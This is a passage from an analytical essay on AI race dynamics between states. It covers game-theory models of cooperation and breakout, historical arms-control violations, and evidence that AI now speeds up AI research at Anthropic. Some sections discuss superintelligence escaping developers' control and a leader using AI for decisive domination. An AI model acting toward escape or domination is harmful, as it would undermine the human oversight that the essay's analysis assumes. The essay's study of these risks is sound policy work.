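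Reducing T helps less when S is very low. If T falls from 2.5 to 1, the required confidence falls from 67% to 33% when S is 0, but only from 92% to 75% when S is −5. A state that fears domination may therefore benefit more from protection against the consequences of being deceived than from a reduction in the prize for deceiving others.

More parties make the problem harder. If a breach by any one of ten others would leave a state at S = −5, and their decisions are independent, it must be about 99% confident that each will comply. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how a party that fears another project might secretly reach superintelligence is tempted to get there first, to avoid being crushed.

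Greater danger could remove the need for trust, but only if it made a state willing to hold back even while its rival raced. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, argued that this requires a much stronger belief in the danger than a verified deal does. For a verified deal, each government only has to prefer mutual restraint to cheating. If each could run superintelligence secretly, restraint might require both to refuse it whatever the other did.

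### Two opposed analyses

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two main assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument along with the second, is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race dangerous in three ways.

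The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before completion. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that slowing down for safety could mean losing. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict. Players in a game don't suffer the consequences of a real war, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

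The second danger is loss of control. Gradual improvement in AI would give other states time to keep up, so a decisive advantage would probably require extremely rapid progress. But rapid progress leaves developers little time to find new ways to control their systems. A system able to defeat every other military would also do the most damage if it escaped control. If this is right, W and d tend to rise together, and a table that varies them separately overstates how tempting the largest gains are.

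The third danger is that whoever controlled superintelligence could also dominate their own country. This is a strong argument against racing to defend democracy, but it may not deter leaders who expect to control superintelligence themselves.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table also gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which contradicts their claim that a state should race if its rival does. Swapping those two numbers makes the table fit the text. A state would then do better on average by holding back if it were more than about 11% confident that its rival would too.

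Another of their examples implies a far stricter requirement. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it races. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. If war and domestic upheaval raised the total risk of racing to 40%, it would need only 60% confidence. Verification can therefore be less reliable when a race would be more dangerous, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

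They also say that states need less confidence when the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is wider, but this isn't always true. If the payoff from mutual restraint (C) rises from 3 to 10 and the payoff from cheating (T) rises from 2.5 to 9.5, the gap between C and the payoff from mutual racing (R) grows from 2 to 9. The required confidence stays at 67%, because mutual restraint is still only 0.5 better than cheating. Raising C lowers the required confidence only if it also increases that lead.

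#### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a less hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two identical countries choose at the same time between careful and accelerated development. One country gets AGI first and receives a larger prize, while the other receives a smaller one. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that is careful alone has less than an even chance. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

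Acceleration pays against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > shared cost

where x is the chance that a country developing carefully alone still comes first. If the left side is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which the RAND report calls a coordination game.

The table uses invented values of 10 for the first prize, 2 for the second prize and 25% for x. Its last column applies the confidence formula to the RAND payoffs.

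| Shared cost | C | T | R | S | Confidence needed to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | No level is enough |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 25% |

As the danger grows, T falls below C and the countries need less trust. But R − S is 2 in every row, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always gains 2 by accelerating too.

Quick detection could reduce both the incentive to cheat and the fear of being cheated. If a careful country could respond soon enough to raise its chance of being first to 45%, the left side of the condition would fall from 2 to 0.4. A shared loss of 1 would then create a stag hunt, in which each country would need to be 40% confident that the other would stay careful before doing so itself.

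Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. If each country chooses one speed and keeps to it, and the shared loss is 1, careful development can still be stable if it yields more than accelerating alone in the rounds before AGI. The necessary advantage per round is 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, 1 if the chance is 50%, and 9 if it is 90%. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

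If the countries can change course, a grim trigger can also sustain cooperation when AGI is far enough away, as long as both do better in the meantime when both are careful than when both accelerate.

The model includes no estimates of the prizes or the danger, so we can't use it to determine which game the United States and China are playing. The report's pessimism rests on the judgement that incentives will favour acceleration until the countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that the shared danger already outweighs the advantage of accelerating, because any advantage big enough to justify a race also creates the danger. Abraham and colleagues treat the advantage and the danger as independent and list a link between them as a possible extension. Neither analysis has data on how closely the two are linked.

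### Once a race has started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large shared danger won't stop a race that is already under way. If a rival is going to deploy dangerous AI anyway, a state faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits, so its decision depends only on the advantage of being first. That advantage is the constant R − S in the RAND example.

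Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AI despite expecting a net loss. This region grows as catastrophe becomes worse, because the expected loss increases while the incentive to go first stays the same. He also predicts that smaller AI disasters would fail to slow the race. Tan explains that the RAND model describes countries that can still choose whether to start a race, whereas his model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The results are compatible, since danger can help preserve an agreement that both sides trust but may do nothing to restore one after that trust has gone.

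The cancellation holds only if a state's own decision to race adds nothing to the danger. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, suppose the cost rises to 4 when both countries accelerate. R falls to 2, S stays at 1, and the required confidence drops from 67% to 50%. At a cost of 5, R and S are equal, and a country no longer gains by joining its rival's race.

There are good reasons to expect some increase in risk. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that competition to develop AGI could lead to pre-emptive strikes or military conflict before anyone has built it. A state that stayed out of the race might avoid provoking one. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still develop superintelligence first, and would do so safely, so pausing reduces the overall risk. Tan's result is therefore most convincing when the rival is almost certain to finish first and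 the other state can do nothing to make the rival's project safer.

### A lower ceiling and a smaller breach

Even in a stag hunt, states have to decide how much AI to allow before they can choose whether to comply. States that feared AI more would agree on a lower capability ceiling, but each might still be tempted to exceed it slightly. If they had set the ceiling at the level best for both, a little more capability would add almost no net harm but would give the violator an advantage over its rival.

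Suppose that exceeding the ceiling by an amount z gives the violator z in extra power but also exposes it to added danger worth hz²/2, where h measures how steeply the danger rises. The violator does best by choosing z = 1/h, for a net gain of 1/(2h). If h is 1, it exceeds the ceiling by 1 and gains 0.5. If h is 10, it exceeds the ceiling by 0.1 and gains 0.05. Greater danger makes the best breach smaller and less rewarding, though some temptation remains, so a modest burden of concealment or chance of punishment could be enough to deter it.

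This depends on power increasing gradually with capability. If a small breach could start an intelligence explosion, the extra power might be enormous. A steep rise in danger at the same point could still deter a violator that expected to lose control, but not one confident of keeping it.

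## What do past arms agreements show about cheating and breakout?

The payoffs in these models are invented, but governments have had to judge real ones. Records from the past century show what they thought a rival could gain by cheating, how much warning they wanted, and what they did when the warning came. None of these cases involves AI, and most involve nuclear weapons, for which officials developed explicit measures of time.

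### How fast could a state make a bomb?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material into weapons. It counts that material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts, which it calls the conversion time. Its 2001 safeguards glossary sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

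| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under the glossary's rule, detection time should roughly match conversion time, on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, and inspectors could notice up to three weeks later and still meet their goal. Conversion time leaves out assembling the weapon, but the goals still allow almost no time for a response. The 2022 IAEA glossary keeps the conversion times but redefines detection time as the time available to detect a step towards a bomb. This is closer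 to a response window, but it still doesn't subtract the time needed to respond.

Inspectors also have to limit false alarms, so they usually set their statistical tests to wrongly indicate missing material no more than 5% of the time. An agency that ran 100 such tests on honest states could still expect up to five false alarms, so it has to investigate discrepancies before accusing anyone, which adds to detection time.

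### Would the cheating matter?

American arms negotiators asked whether a violation would do any harm before the United States could respond. Paul Nitze, who negotiated over medium-range missiles in the 1980s, called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. His test considers both the time available to respond and the size of the violation, since it excludes breaches too small to matter militarily.

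Spotting something odd on a satellite photograph is only the start of detection. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes analysts reconciling ambiguous data, then political leaders judging whether it shows a violation, and only after that a choice of response. Leaders who would rather not find a violation can delay their judgment.

When the Senate considered New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, US military leaders assured senators that a Russian breakout would be unlikely to matter militarily, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. A classified State Department report, quoted by The Washington Times (2010), called the benefits to Russia of cheating or breakout "questionable". The United States would have kept enough weapons to retaliate whatever Russia added.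 However, the senators noted that a breakout could matter more as both arsenals shrank. They required an annual report on the treaty that had to address, among other questions, whether a "strategic imbalance" endangered the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty has since expired without a replacement (VCDNP, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). So the treaty did not survive a wider collapse in relations, even though cheating on it offered little gain.

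### Iran's twelve months

Iran and six world powers bargained directly over breakout time in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* traces the measure to those talks and defines it as the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. A country with that material still has to build the weapon and a means of delivering it, so breakout time ends well before the gain from defection becomes irreversible. The figures below are US government estimates or targets.

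| Period | Time to produce material for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months |
| While both sides kept to the deal | At least 12 months |
| February 2023 | About 12 days |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks |

The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by cutting the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and the stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly ten tonnes to 300 kg. The stock matters because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is in the early stages of enrichment. Uranium enriched to 60% has already been through nearly all of that work, so breakout time fell to days after Iran began enriching to that level in 2021.

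A twelve-month breakout time gave inspectors time to report a breach and governments time to argue about it and respond with sanctions or a military strike. A twelve-day breakout could begin and end between two monthly inspections. The longer breakout time was also temporary. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says that the limits would keep it at a year for more than a decade. The Wisconsin Project's *The Iran Deal* quotes President Obama conceding that it would later fall "almost down to zero" as Iran's permitted capacity grew.

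The breakout estimates covered only known plants, and outsiders could not tell when a breakout at a secret plant had begun. US intelligence thought Iran would more likely use secret plants, according to the Arms Control Association, and Iran had done so before. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* recounts that negotiations began in 2003 after inspectors reported clandestine facilities at Natanz.

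The 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed after the United States withdrew in May 2018, not because Iran rushed to build a bomb. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied when the United States withdrew, and Iran exceeded the limits step by step from the following year. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The long breakout time under the deal had made cheating unattractive to Iran, but it did not prevent a new American president from withdrawing.

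### The Washington Naval Treaty

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. Japan could keep 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, while Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

A country would have gained little by building a battleship in secret, because construction took years and other governments would probably have learned of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of a new battleship from one source or another, and a French remark that nobody could lay a keel without the world knowing. The treaty had no inspectors, but espionage and newspapers were enough to count ships, and a rival could start building its own years before the new ship was finished.

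Tonnage was harder to check than the number of ships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, list breaches by several parties. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, and so was an Italian cruiser. Two American carriers were about 36,000 tons each under a limit of 33,000, which the US Navy justified by a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons of protection against bombs and torpedoes. They also cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics inhibited a response to those it knew about or suspected. This still fits Coe and Vaynman's account, because the British had expected to miss small excesses and thought them marginal.

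Downs and colleagues wrongly list the battleship *Yamato* as a violation. She was 95% heavier than announced and had 18-inch guns, but Japan laid her down in November 1937. It had given the required two years' notice in December 1934, and its treaty obligations expired at the end of 1936. The largest excess therefore came after an open and lawful exit, although Japan hid the ship's size.

Leaving freed Japan from the 3:5 ratio, but building a larger fleet would have taken many years. Japan's reasons for leaving were largely political. A faction of naval officers had long considered the ratio humiliating and dangerous, the army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and the civilian politicians who had defended the naval treaties were losing power. The United States had ample time to respond and did so slowly. Congress authorised a fleet up to the treaty limits in 1934, a 20% expansion in 1938 and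 a further 70% expansion in July 1940.

American rearmament would eventually have cancelled Japan's gain, but it also created the kind of danger Powell described, because it gave Japan a reason to fight before it took effect. Japanese planners in 1941 expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American one to about 30% by 1944. Rearmament was not the only reason for the attack on Pearl Harbor, and an oil embargo was probably a stronger one.

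### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. There was no treaty and there were no inspections. Each country had only said that it would not test. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Soviet leaders said they would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no pledge to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

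In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons designers to prepare for nuclear tests that autumn. On 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it began two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. This was an open breakout after a short covert phase, because the Soviet government prepared in secret but could not hide the tests themselves.

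The United States tested underground within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. It took nearly eight months to begin a series of tests in the atmosphere, where it could try out larger weapons, because it had let its preparations lapse during the moratorium. The Soviet Union therefore completed an atmospheric series before the United States could start one.

How much the Soviet Union gained from the tests is uncertain. In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy said that they had not given it superiority. He argued that the data could help it make a much larger advance if the West didn't test too, and he ruled out another uninspected moratorium. Kennedy had a motive to stress the danger because he was defending his decision to resume atmospheric tests, but even he described the immediate gain as limited.

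Other causes seem at least as important. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range weapons, and Khrushchev wanted to intimidate the West during the Berlin crisis, after East Germany began building the Wall in August. The Soviets also had little to lose by breaking the agreement, since nobody had signed anything and the other side had already reserved the right to stop complying.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections, with the Americans asking for seven a year and the Soviets offering three. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on safeguards, including the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly, which would shorten the delay in responding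 to a Soviet violation.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force from March 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the convention and expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

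The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts argued over that explanation for more than a decade. Convincing evidence of the programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Detection therefore took about fourteen and a half years from the convention's entry into force.

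Even then, Britain and the United States at first pressed the Soviet government in private, because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while they were negotiating over nuclear arms and the future of Europe. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. American and British visits to suspect sites broke down within a few years, and US officials have continued to doubt that the whole programme ended.

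No one has shown that the programme gave the Soviet Union a military advantage that its nuclear weapons did not already provide. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 partly because he saw little military use for it. But under the formula based on Fearon's model, even a modest gain could make cheating worthwhile. If C is 3, R is 1 and the discount rate is 10%, a violator that expects to go unanswered for fourteen and a half years does better by cheating whenever T exceeds about 3.6, which is a fifth more than the value of compliance.

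Compliance was also less attractive because many Soviet officials assumed that the United States had kept a secret programme, so they expected S in the payoff table if they complied. Scientists who wanted money for molecular biology had also promoted the weapons work to the leadership. The largest of these violations therefore resulted more from mistrust, lobbying and the lack of verification than from a large gain from cheating.

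### Two smaller breaches

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could also help guide missile defences. The Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, around 1979. American satellites found it in 1983, and Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the site before the radar became operational. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War advocacy paper, cited missile-tracking radars as evidence that Soviet violations were often militarily significant. The U.S. Senate report, written with more hindsight, attributed the choice of Krasnoyarsk to the cost of building in a permitted location.

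The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the charge throughout. Russia already had missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, so the 9M729 changed the balance only modestly, though it was cheaper and easier to hide.

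| Case | Gain | Speed | When others noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Small from heavier ships, larger from leaving | Years per ship | Two years' notice of exit, but many tonnage breaches missed | Little response to breaches, then American rearmament |
| Test moratorium | Weapons data, no superiority | Weeks to prepare, two months of tests | At once | US tests underground in two weeks, in the atmosphere in nearly eight months |
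| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubtful | Many years | Suspicion after 1979, convincing evidence in 1989 | Private pressure, admission in 1992 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Lower costs, perhaps some help to missile defence | Unfinished after a decade | 1983 | Protests, admission and dismantling |
| 9M729 missile | Modest | Several years | Public accusation in 2014 | US withdrawal in 2019 |

Faster gains shortened the useful warning, most clearly in 1961. But the size of the gain explains little of the variation, since defection offered no path to dominance in any of the five cases and the parties broke or left the agreements anyway. The cases were chosen because the agreements failed, so they can't show how often governments cheat.

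Governments that noticed a violation often took years to act on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is typically slow to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The institute is sceptical of arms control in general, but the handling of the biological weapons evidence supports it on this point, as do the five years the United States took to withdraw from the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. Restraint was not always a mistake, because a government that leaves over a minor breach may lose more from the end of the agreement than from the breach.

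Domestic change can also help adversaries reach agreements. Gorbachev's arrival made the INF Treaty possible. Jane Vaynman's book on arms control, described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from events such as leadership transitions can enable such agreements.

### Were the successes too easy?

What Downs and colleagues call the "managerial school" had found that states mostly comply with treaties without much threat of punishment. These researchers argued that violations come mainly from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or social and economic change, and are better handled by discussion than by sanctions. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding of high compliance but disputed what it meant. Like Fearon, they saw a selection effect. States tend to sign treaties they expect to be kept, so good compliance may show only that the treaties required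 little.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two states each start with a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for cooperating. A punishment lasting two periods is needed to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

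The Cold War SALT agreements set limits that were easy to comply with, because a violator would have gained little that it could not get legally. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the level the two sides already had or were building. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%.

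The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with this argument. It abolished a whole class of missiles, and both sides destroyed theirs. Downs and colleagues replied that we can't measure a treaty's depth against the plans of a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist. The objection is fair for treaties signed as the Soviet Union was collapsing, but less convincing for the INF Treaty, which was signed four years earlier. Downs and colleagues also concede that some deep agreements have lasted with little enforcement.

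Their conclusion about what can be inferred from the compliance record still holds despite these exceptions. An AI agreement that made each party give up a large, quick advantage would be deep, and most of the good record comes from shallower agreements. They found "precious little evidence" that states could go much further without stronger enforcement, and cited Fred Iklé's point that detection matters mainly for the reaction it provokes.

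### When inspection is itself a threat

Inspections could ease fears of secret cheating, but states often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman explain that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may also give it information it could use to attack or outbuild the other.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period a secret attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off a successful violator is than one that the monitor catches and punishes, S is the extra value that the deal creates for the two states together, and δ is the weight on the next period. A deal can deter cheating if

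δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the violator expects to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. Suppose, with invented values, that S = 10, G = 50, k = 0.2 and δ = 0.99. If a secret attempt has a 2% chance of success each month, the monitor needs about a 6% chance of detecting it each month. If the chance of success doubles to 4%, the monitor needs about 15%. A faster violator therefore requires closer monitoring, which also reveals more about the party being monitored.

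The second requirement limits how much inspection the monitored state can safely accept. Past some level of openness, the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Thorough inspections would have had to cover his palaces and the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. Iraq therefore could not prove that it had disarmed without making a coup easier.

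The same trade-off prevented limits on aircraft between the world wars. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military planes, so only intrusive inspection could have verified such limits. British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how low their military stocks had fallen. In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and American officials decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The later deal gave inspectors narrower access and included a sensor at a missile factory, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

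One of Coe and Vaynman's results seems to contradict the rule that no agreement survives when breakout is faster than the response. They show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value besides compliance, a deal would be possible even if one state could quickly gain a decisive capability and the other could respond only slowly. They reason that perfect monitoring would leave the slower state no worse off than if it had never made the deal, since its rival could have armed then too. The deal also gives the faster state a better settlement in return for its restraint, so C rises towards what that state could have gained by arming. In the calculations based on Fearon's model, C stays fixed.

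Coe and Vaynman's argument assumes that complying doesn't weaken the slower state's ability to respond. The test moratorium did not meet that condition, because the Americans lost months of readiness while they waited. The theory is consistent with the historical cases, but the cases don't prove it. Coe and Vaynman have to infer how severe each government thought the trade-off was, and other causes, such as Iraqi miscalculation, could have produced the same refusals.

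### What carries over to AI

Like battleships, the largest AI data centres are expensive and take a long time to build, so a rival can see and count them. Their use is harder to see. A building full of chips might be training a forbidden system or serving ordinary customers, much as an interwar aircraft factory could make military or civilian planes. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which have no distinctive physical form. Counting sites could thus be feasible, while checking how much computing goes to each use, the equivalent of checking a warship's tonnage, stays difficult.

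Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find that a technology is hard to control when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and when it is used throughout both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Uses that are hard to tell apart require more intrusive checks, which are more dangerous to accept when the technology is so widely used. AI has both features. An inspector who could see enough of a training run to judge whether it broke a limit might also learn methods worth stealing, so any checks would need something like the narrow sensor used under the INF Treaty.

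The moratorium's lesson about readiness applies directly to AI agreements. A party that pauses AI development and lets its research teams disperse would take longer to respond to a defection, and a rival that kept its teams together could exploit that delay. But keeping every party ready to resume development also shortens breakout time for any party that decides to defect.

The nuclear measures don't work well for AI. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's figures for material and conversion time were the same in 2022 as in 2001. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a decisive AI system, and better methods can lower the amount from year to year. An AI inspector could still set a timeliness goal, meaning a target for how quickly to detect a violation, but would have to keep revising it.

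Nuclear arsenals also limited the harm that cheating could do, as American officials judged in the case of New START. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less. It is unknown whether a country with the second-best AI could deter the leader as nuclear arsenals do. If it could, a capability ceiling that left every party with strong AI systems would similarly reduce the value of exceeding it slightly. Such a ceiling would also leave each party closer to breakout.

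## How large and how fast could the gain from advanced AI be?

Whether the country with the second-best AI could deter the leader depends on what kinds of power the leader could get from its AI, and how quickly.

### Bostrom's two durations

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Bostrom compared how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with how far the runner-up trails the leader. If the transition takes weeks and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts, whereas if it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

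We can therefore learn little from the length of a lead in months until we know how fast the leader is progressing. Writers since Bostrom have tried to work out how quickly a leader could gain power by particular routes. It could use AI to speed up AI research, to outgrow other countries' economies, or to defeat their armed forces.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. Better models help researchers find more efficient training methods, and those methods yield better models from the same chips. This feedback loop matters most for breakout because it could run inside existing data centres, without new factories or power stations.

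Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop must be to keep itself going. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it would speed up even with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their calibrated model this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

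The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They put the last term at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic.

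Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear gain. At 9%, the three terms multiply to about 0.6, so adding 1% to research effort would lead to better models that added a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. These additions would shrink toward zero, but they would bring the total increase to more than double the original 1%.

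Plausible changes to the estimates could reverse that conclusion. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but it is also an average over a period when the effect was probably rising. The estimated return to research is no more certain. One estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, the threshold rises instead. They have some reason to suspect this, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

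#### What happened inside Anthropic

Later evidence suggests a stronger effect. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI, and that the model was far from substituting for its research staff.

Six weeks later METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's best guess was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident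 that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to AI.

The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, a little short of Anthropic's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told US regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it.

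Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

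Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what colleagues had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research productivity had doubled between the two models, the 15% threshold would be met as long as the models were no more than about 4.5 index points apart. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews, and writing code 12 times as fast doesn't make research 12 times as fast, because experiments still need time and chips.

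A doubled pace also doesn't mean that progress is self-sustaining, since Anthropic was still adding compute and people still directed the work. METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence about whether that speed-up will cause further speed-ups.

#### What could stall the loop

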